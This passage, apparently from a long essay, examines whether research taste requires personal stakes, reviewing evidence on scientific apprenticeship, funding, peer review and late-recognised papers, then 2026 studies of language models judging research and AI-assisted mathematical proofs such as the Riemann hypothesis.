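Polanyi thought that research took skill as well as passion. *Personal Knowledge*, which sets out his theory of passions, also says that nobody can fully put this skill into words. An apprentice learns it by watching a master, and picks up rules that the master follows but cannot state. A scientist recorded by Web of Stories likewise says that the craft of research "is not learned in books", and could not say what it consists of when asked.

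Polanyi named some of the standards that apprentices absorb. He thought that scientists value a result for its accuracy, its importance to the rest of a science and the interest of its subject. Strength in one, in his view, can make up for weakness in another. For example, people find living things more interesting than falling stones, but physics makes up for this with its precision. A field's members share such standards well enough to argue about particular cases, although Thomas Kuhn held that the standards can change.

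The best-known evidence for apprenticeship comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's *Scientific Elite*, which followed the careers of Americans who won Nobel prizes between 1907 and 1972. Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 who were then living in the United States. In an early count, 34 of 55 American laureates had worked when young under scientists who also won the prize. Nearly all those interviewed stressed the importance of finding problems as well as solving them, and they typically said they had acquired a sense for this during their training. One recalled learning that an unimportant experiment is as hard as an important one, and often harder.

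Teaching is only one explanation of these lineages. Ambitious students sought out eminent scientists, who took the most promising applicants. The teachers also had good equipment and useful contacts, and some lobbied for their former students to win the prize. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) tries to separate some of these influences in economics by comparing winners with others who could have won. The greatest advantage came from having a laureate among one's own students, which training can hardly explain. Nominations may explain it, since past laureates can nominate candidates. Among economists who deserved the prize, having studied under a laureate reduced the chance of winning. The lineages are therefore weak evidence that teachers pass on taste. The laureates gave more direct evidence when they described their training, but they were explaining their own success in hindsight.

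If they were even partly right, many leading scientists work with a sense of relevance borrowed from teachers who had borrowed theirs. A language model may not be able to borrow the same thing, because an apprentice sees which problems the master considers and drops, while published papers mostly record the problems that somebody pursued. A model trained only on papers gets a lopsided sample of the master's choices. But more complete records of how scientists choose problems could narrow this gap in the training data, even if the model still had nothing to lose.

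### When a career is at risk

If having a career at stake sharpened scientists' judgment, they should make worse choices when their careers are under less threat. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding US biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds selected scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mostly funds specific projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure. The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They used statistical weights to make the two groups' earlier records as similar as possible.

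The scientists with more secure funding published 39% more papers than the researchers expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They moved into new topics more often. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before their appointment.

The institute chose people it considered exceptional, and weighting can correct only for recorded differences. The appointments also brought money and prestige. The appointed scientists still faced career risk, because the institute reviewed them and could let them go. The study provides good evidence that an early threat to a career can discourage exploration, but little evidence about what scientists would choose without any career risk.

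Established reputations can also affect what other people dare to study. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They used a computer program to group papers into small subfields by content, then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

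After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise in outsiders' papers was largest in the most-cited 1%, at about 38%, and there was no rise in the least-cited quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, drawing on newer research and on ideas from elsewhere.

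Few of the 452 stars were in a position to keep these people out. In their last five years, only three sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. The rise was also concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, although in some subfields the star's surviving collaborators seem to have helped keep newcomers away.

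The evidence for this reluctance comes from publication patterns, since nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. The study also doesn't show that the stars were wrong, because the new work seldom overturned the old. But it suggests that important contributions can go unmade for years while the people who could make them judge the risk to themselves too high.

### How far reviewers agree

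Scientists also judge importance when they review each other's work. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, return to an experiment that they ran in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees decided as follows:

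| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed about roughly 39%. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, it was several times larger, and the committees disagreed about 23.0% of papers, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

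To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

y = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of a paper's score that all its reviewers share, b is how generous or harsh a reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once b is removed, the shared part accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 50% of the variation. This comes close to measuring how much of their taste reviewers share, though the scores covered rigour and clarity as well as importance.

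Agreement would not make the shared half correct. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. In *On Scientific Evaluation and its relation to Understanding, Imagination, and Taste* (2012), the computer scientist Oded Goldreich argues that people can evaluate subjectively and still claim that their evaluations hold for everyone. Checking that claim requires comparing the evaluations with what happened later.

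Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations papers had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and of these, the ones with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers could identify poor papers but were bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of importance, and any correlation looks weaker among papers that have all passed the same review. Even so, the scores were almost no help in identifying which accepted papers would matter most.

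Co-authors also disagree about the importance of their papers, though they know the work well and share a much larger stake in it than reviewers do. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues surveyed authors at the 2021 conference for *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare* (2022). The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when only about 25% of papers got in. When co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed about a third of the time, which is about as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions.

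### Work recognised decades later

In 1845 John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer working in India, sent the Royal Society a paper that explained the pressure and temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. One referee called it "nothing but nonsense". The physicist Lord Rayleigh found the paper in the society's archives and had it published in 1892, nine years after Waterston's death. By then others had worked out the theory independently. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and biologists paid them little attention until 1900.

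In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers to find out how common such cases are. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. Then they added up how far the paper fell below the line each year, dividing each gap by that year's citations if there was more than one. A paper that gains one citation a year stays on the line and scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and ten in the next scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to those recognized very late. Many of the late successes came in a different field from the one where the paper was first published.

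A paper can succeed late without earlier readers having made a mistake. A 1958 method for making graphite oxide has one of the highest scores. Its citations rose sharply after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for similar sheets. Readers in 1960 had no such use for it. Waterston's theory, by contrast, addressed a question that physicists of his time were already asking.

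Polanyi had a similar experience as a young chemist. During the First World War he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He later recalled that Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber heard him defend it in Berlin and rejected it because it conflicted with what physicists then believed about the forces between atoms. New physics removed the objection around 1930, but chemists continued to neglect the theory for many years. In 1963, Polanyi called the rejection a mistake but defended the system that produced it, arguing that science needs an orthodoxy and can allow only limited dissent from it.

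Einstein cared about the truth, and he had no career at risk in Polanyi's theory. He and Haber applied the best standards available, which failed because nobody yet understood the forces that the theory depended on. One would expect learned taste to fail this way in a new domain. If a language model overlooks an important idea that has no precedent, it may be failing as eminent scientists have failed. To blame its lack of stakes, one would have to show that it does worse than people with the same information.

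### Caring about the answer

Defenders of the importance of stakes can best reply that caring about the truth differs from having a career at risk. The evidence on funding and on the deaths of star scientists concerns careers and reputations, and Haugeland never claimed that fear of losing a grant helps anyone understand anything. The scientists with secure funding may have done better because they could follow what they cared about. Hamming mentions that Charles Darwin wrote down every piece of evidence that seemed to contradict his beliefs because he would otherwise forget it, which someone who wanted only to be thought right would have had no reason to do.

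This reply is a good one, and it explains why some people pursue an awkward fact that others drop. But Darwin also had to understand his theory to see that a particular fact contradicted it. Kepler's regular solids and Einstein's rejection of Polanyi's theory show that people who care can still be wrong about what is important. Caring may still be necessary, but these studies cannot show that, because all the scientists in them presumably cared to some degree and none of the studies measured how much.

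Scientists plausibly acquire taste only because they care, since they have to give years of attention to a subject and could always be doing something else. A bored apprentice would learn little even from a great master. It is less clear that a language model has to care, because training adjusts it to the text whether or not anything matters to it. The evidence on human scientists does not include a judge who has learned from their record and does not care how the research turns out.

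## Whether language models can judge which research matters

Language models have learned from scientists' published record and, as far as anyone knows, have no stake in how research turns out. In 2026 several groups tested whether such models can have research taste. The results range from better than human experts to no better than chance, largely because the groups set different tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. A model might predict which of two papers other scientists will cite, choose a problem to work on, or choose the next experiment on someone else's problem.

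### Predicting which papers scientists will cite

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one, receiving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

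The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers published up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Citations in mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
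| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 81.6% on the first test without any of this training, so models had already learned from ordinary text much of what predicts citations. Further training on computer science papers also helped them in physics. This is good evidence that a system with no stakes can learn what a scientific community will value and apply some of what it learns to new papers and other fields.

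The task was fairly easy, however, because one paper in each pair had clearly outdone the other. A model could do well on such pairs even if, like the conference reviewers Cortes and Lawrence studied, it could only spot weak papers. Some of what it learns is how scientists behave. In one example, a trained model correctly chose a paper about a training algorithm over one about making training data. Its reasons included "citation momentum" and the expectation that algorithms stay useful longer than data methods in a fast-moving field.

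Citations are also a poor guide to the cases that matter most here. If someone had trained a model this way in 1890, the training would have rewarded it for ranking Mendel's experiments on heredity below a now-forgotten paper that botanists often cited at the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that important papers can go uncited for years.

They also used a trained judge to reward a second model for proposing follow-up research. Three other language models preferred the second model's ideas to those it produced before this training 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows only that one model learned to produce ideas that other models prefer.

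### Proposing what a field will do next

A scientist choosing a problem doesn't have two finished abstracts to compare. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science as it stood at the end of 2025. The agents ran on six language models and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers compared these with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

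One comparison measured how much a proposal and a paper drew on the same earlier work, by dividing the number of sources both cited by the number at least one cited. If each cites 40 sources and they share 10, the score is 10/70, or about 14%. To compare ideas, a language model summarised each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each heading of a human paper, a model then checked whether any of the most similar proposals matched it.

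Rare matches counted for more. Each heading had a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that heading. In code generation, about a quarter of human papers match another on the problem, which gives a weight of 2. Fewer than 4% match on the research plan, which gives a weight of almost 5.

Because human researchers do not closely anticipate one another's work either, Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other and used the result as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas was only about 12%, so the agents anticipated roughly 2% of the weighted content of the human papers.

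The agents came closer to the human papers in the problems they addressed than in the solutions they proposed. For example, one human paper addressed the time large models lose fetching parts of themselves from storage by training such a model to reuse recently fetched parts. An agent addressed the same problem but left the model unchanged, proposing a separate program to predict which parts the model would need and fetch them early.

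The researchers conclude that proposals resembling no human paper are mostly weaker ideas, not good ideas that people have missed. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. Reviewers also rated how likely each idea was to succeed. On this question, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the papers, and proposals that matched none scored 26 points below.

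That is probably true of most of them, but the review cannot rule out a few exceptions. Reviewers estimated whether the proposals would succeed, and nobody tried them. The human papers described ideas that had already survived enough testing for someone to write them up. The reviewers also guessed that a proposal came from an AI in 86% of cases, so they were often not really judging blind.

The comparison with later papers has problems too. By August 2026 human authors had been reading each other's new work for months, while the agents could search only papers published up to the end of 2025. Four of the six models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from the reviewers, which suggests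 that resemblance to human research is not a good measure of taste.

### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment of proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to answer questions such as why a defence that does well in tests fails in use. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When a researcher said they were strongly confident in a revised judgment, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

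For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these judgments 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and every other model they tested scored within the range that guessing could produce. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points.

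Part of the gap arose because models focused on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, models improved by 17 points when the researchers removed the question from the prompt. The models had learned in training to treat a request as a guide to what is relevant, and here that made them worse at judging importance.

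In November, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* on how language models choose the next step midway through a research project. They gave eight models the goals and results of 19 recent machine learning papers and asked them to choose between a next step that the paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 such pairs in both orders. They chose the authors' recommendation both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15% to 36%. In the rest, their choice changed with the order. Guessing would have picked the authors' recommendation both times in 25% of pairs.

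One of the papers described a scientific assistant made of several cooperating agents. Its authors wanted to build a better system for coordinating them. Claude Opus 4.5 instead chose to make the agents more reliable over long tasks, because an assistant that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps only about 35% of the time. When the researchers asked the model to predict what the authors would do, it switched to the authors' choice. This suggests the model could tell what the authors cared about even though it disagreed with them, and its argument for reliability is reasonable.

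Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and say that the alternative could be the better direction. Ten people who tried some of the pairs chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. A crude program that always picked the option worded more like the project description would have matched the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence of judgment.

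### The trouble with agreement as a measure

When a model disagrees with people about which research matters, it may have failed to identify what is important, or it may have identified something they missed. A score based on agreement counts both as errors, which could distort the results.

Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better. People identify it with probability h and a model identifies it with probability m. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

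hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

For a model that is always right, m = 1 and this equals h. So if people were right only 60% of the time, a perfect judge would score 60% on TASTE, the same as Fable 5 did.

If the researchers' mistakes are unrelated to one another's, their agreement makes such a flattering explanation unlikely. Two people who are each right 87% of the time agree in about 77% of cases. The labels in TASTE would then be right about 87% of the time and Fable 5 about 64% of the time, so the model would still be a much worse judge than the researchers.

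But if the researchers share a false assumption, they will agree with one another and all be wrong. A model that avoids their mistake then scores lower, and training it to agree with them makes its judgment worse. Shared mistakes are most likely in a novel domain, because nobody there yet knows which features matter. The physicists who rejected Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to surfaces also agreed with one another. The way Baig and colleagues chose their pairs also excluded proposals that left researchers unsure, and a truly unfamiliar idea would probably have been among them.

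Some evidence suggests that scientists share a leaning towards the familiar. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes how 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they valued the probability that an idea was true more than its novelty. A small model trained on these ratings captured their judgments up to 27% better than leading models did. It presumably also learned their preference for familiar ideas.

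Some tests rely only partly on human answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle, such as those in philosophy. Agreement with expert ratings, nearly all of them by one researcher, makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% measures consistency. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" has made a mistake, whatever experts think about A. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the whole index, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Consistency checks can expose errors that people share, but a model can pass them and still be wrong about what matters.

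### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

A more direct check is to carry out the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for ideas about language models in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea, without knowing its source, and spent about 100 hours carrying it out. They could adjust experimental details but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

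| Average score out of 10 | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their advantage, and the human ideas ended up slightly ahead. With only 43 projects, this final difference could be due to chance. The scores of the AI ideas also fell more than those of the human ideas, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

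Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study is weak evidence of what current models can do, but its lesson about measurement still holds. Anyone who had relied on expert opinion before the experiments would have concluded that the model had better taste than people. The experts were judging ideas in their own field, yet most of their scores were only weakly related to the scores the same ideas received later.

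### Running every experiment an agent proposes

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined whether agents can tell which of their own ideas are worth trying. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven papers about language technology from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a target for each, predicted whether the experiment would meet it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

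Of the 415 proposed experiments, 194 counted as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models also tended to have the same ideas. One paper described a method for faster text generation and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight attempts by the four larger models began by proposing the same check of that argument.

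The rankings added much less. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did nearly as well, trailing by three percentage points (uncertainty range −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly.

The agents' predictions were somewhat better than their rankings. Kanke scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment met its target, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The agents averaged 0.192, while always predicting the usual success rate would have averaged 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five plans, so the agents' own reading and searching had not measurably improved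 their predictions.

Because every experiment was run, this study can show what an agent would have missed by following its own ranking. But AI models judged which results were valuable, and two of those models were also among the six being tested. Kanke did not ask human researchers to propose or rank experiments, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen better.

### Outdoing experts on a fixed problem

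Models do best when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system, the same for models and humans, wrote the code, so programming skill made little difference. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one specialised AI chip, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

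They measured taste by how much computing time it saves. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They averaged these multipliers across repeated runs and the eight problems. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, each of its runs cost $282, including computing, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

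From 2023 to December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models have therefore recently become much quicker to reach a good result, but there is no sign that the quality of their final results is improving any faster than before.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a system with nothing at stake can exercise a real part of research taste. The outcome was a score on data the models had not seen, so a model got credit when it disagreed with the experts and was right. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but their interest in the field did not keep them ahead of the models.

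The experts were still better at accounting for chance. The strongest of them began by repeating an experiment to see how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less basis for telling a real effect from a lucky run.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify the originality of 540 of the models' final submissions by comparing them with the published literature. Most of the more successful ones combined several known methods. The classifying model judged no component to be entirely new in any of the 540, or in any of the experts' submissions. Both people and models therefore did well on these problems by recombining published work. That fits the view that recombination is enough, although problems a person can make progress on within 40 hours of computing may rarely require anything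 else.

The clear measure of success also helped. For four of the problems, the researchers hid the measure and told the model only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0 then had to guess what counted and build its own tests, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. The experts also had the measure, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with people who lacked it too. Even so, the model still did about half as well without the measure, so it had evidently worked out a good deal of what mattered.

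### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model does | What its choices are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Compares two papers | Later citations |
| Zhong and colleagues | Proposes research | Later papers and reviewers' ratings |
| Baig and colleagues | Compares two proposals | A confident researcher's scores |
| Trehan and Chopra | Chooses a project's next direction | The authors' recommendation |
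| Si and colleagues | Proposes research | Reviewers' scores after the experiments |
| Kanke | Proposes and ranks experiments | AI auditors' verdicts after the experiments |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Chooses experiments on a fixed problem | A score on unseen data |

Only the last three studies relied on experimental results. In two of them, someone still had to judge how valuable the results were. The third, TasteVal, avoided this only because its designers had set the goal in advance. Citations are also an outcome, but they measure how much attention scientists gave the research, not whether it succeeded.

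The closer a task comes to choosing a problem, the harder it is to score without asking people. One reason is that it can take years to see where a line of research leads. Another is that an automatic score needs a goal, and choosing a research problem is partly choosing a goal. Good results on fixed problems and poor ones on choosing proposals therefore cannot show that models lack one particular ability, because the tasks and the quality of the measurement both differ.

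### What scientists leave to AI

AI companies appear to have been cautious about letting agents choose research problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how four leading AI companies were using agents in February and March 2026. According to Kanke, it saw no sign that any of them let agents decide what to research or how to spend money. This is evidence of what the companies delegated at the time rather than what agents could do, and the strongest models in the studies above came out later.

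Individual scientists divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked it what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

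Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI was saving them nearly seven hours a week but that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

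A longer backlog of untested hypotheses makes research taste more valuable, because somebody has to decide which ones to test. It also makes taste harder to measure, because untested hypotheses produce no outcomes. If a scientist or a model wrongly passes over a good hypothesis, the mistake may go unnoticed.

### Results that would favour each view

So far these studies give little support to the view that only a system with stakes can tell what matters. Models did worse than people on TASTE, but part of the shortfall came from their attention to the question in the prompt, which has no obvious connection to stakes. The view would gain support if models kept improving at fixed problems but stopped improving at choosing problems, even when they had the same information and tools as scientists and records of the ideas scientists had considered and dropped. The comparison would have to use outcomes,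 because people on either side could interpret mere disagreement between models and scientists as support for their view.

If recombination is enough, a model should be able to choose research directions well just by reading. A fair test would be to give a model and some specialists the same early papers from a new field and ask each to pick the most promising directions before anyone has explored them. If the model's choices turned out at least as well as the specialists' across several new fields, it would be hard to argue that borrowed relevance fails in novel domains. Success in predicting citations in established fields is much weaker evidence, because models have read so much about what those fields value.

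If search is what matters, agents should choose poorly at first and much better once they can try things. Kanke proposes a study that could test this. An agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and revises the plan after the first results, while human researchers do the same with an equal budget. Adding a group of agents that never see their results would show how much of any improvement came from the trials. If the agents improved only when someone also gave them a score, that would be evidence against the idea that artificial curiosity can substitute for a goal.

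Each of these tests would also have to include options that the participants rejected. The alloy laboratory could ask its technicians and a model to rank a year of odd readings by how much they deserve a second look. It would then have to investigate all of them, including those that both ranked last.

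## What AI proofs of 2026 show about relevance inside a problem

In mathematics, unlike in the alloy laboratory, a computer can verify a finished proof regardless of what experts think of it. A problem that has been open for decades also has no successful precedent, even if mathematicians have written thousands of pages about it. In 2026 AI systems solved or helped to solve several such problems. What these results imply about AI's borrowed sense of relevance depends on whether people or the AI systems chose each problem, chose the approach and found the decisive steps.

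### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. If true, his hypothesis would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. This limit can be stated using the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every whole number up to X that is a prime p or a power of p. For X = 100, the sum is about 94. The hypothesis is true exactly if the gap between the sum and X never grows much faster than √X.

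On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement, then ran several proof checkers on it.

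In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they found the proof. It derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for a related statement about the number of solutions to certain equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 120 has at most 120 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 12 solutions.

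A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivative in this sense, so using Stepanov's method on the primes requires a substitute for repeated zeros.

Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and steered them to the right counterpart in the full problem. This led them to consider a chain of theta lifts, which are a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed using √X lifts for a von Mangoldt sum up to X, with each lift imitating a repeat, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

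By this account, a person chose the problem and the general direction, the person and Claude both contributed to the approach, and Claude found many of the decisive steps. Alpöge's account calls for some caution because he works for the company that makes Claude. But he was giving up credit for the most famous result in his field, and he was specific about which parts he had guided.

Some of their starting material was very new. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a result about a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with a generalised version of the hypothesis on 16 November. Somebody had to see that a rival company's result bore on the primes, and they could not have learned that from the older literature.

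### The Navier–Stokes equations and a disputed hint

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion. Friction, ν∆u, smooths the motion out. The other terms are the pressure p and an outside force f, such as stirring. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In a much simpler example, a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at the rate y² blows up at t = 1, because y = 1/(1 − t).

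On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. According to Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI says it took up the open Millennium problems on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. It later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University.

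So OpenAI picked its problem from a list people had made, and had reason to think a solution was within reach. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether it had more to go on. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as the forum user anaguma recounts in *anaguma's Shortform*, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI tackled the proof after learning that the two were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies seeing their work and says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

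If OpenAI is right, its agents found the approach as well as the steps, but if Buckmaster is right, they borrowed the most important judgment of relevance, that this method could work, and supplied the rest. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came first. The hint matters more than the earlier published research for the question of where relevance comes from, since everyone had access to that research and nobody had solved the problem with it.

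Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. They showed that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which is harder to prove because one can't choose a force that drives the fluid towards the blow-up. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, discusses both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proofs were heavily AI-assisted, but here two people had picked the problem and pursued it for more than a year, so the proofs are weaker evidence about what a model can find by itself.

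### Three more problems

Three days later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full. A shortcut computes the determinant of that table in only a few thousand steps, and the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rows. The proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

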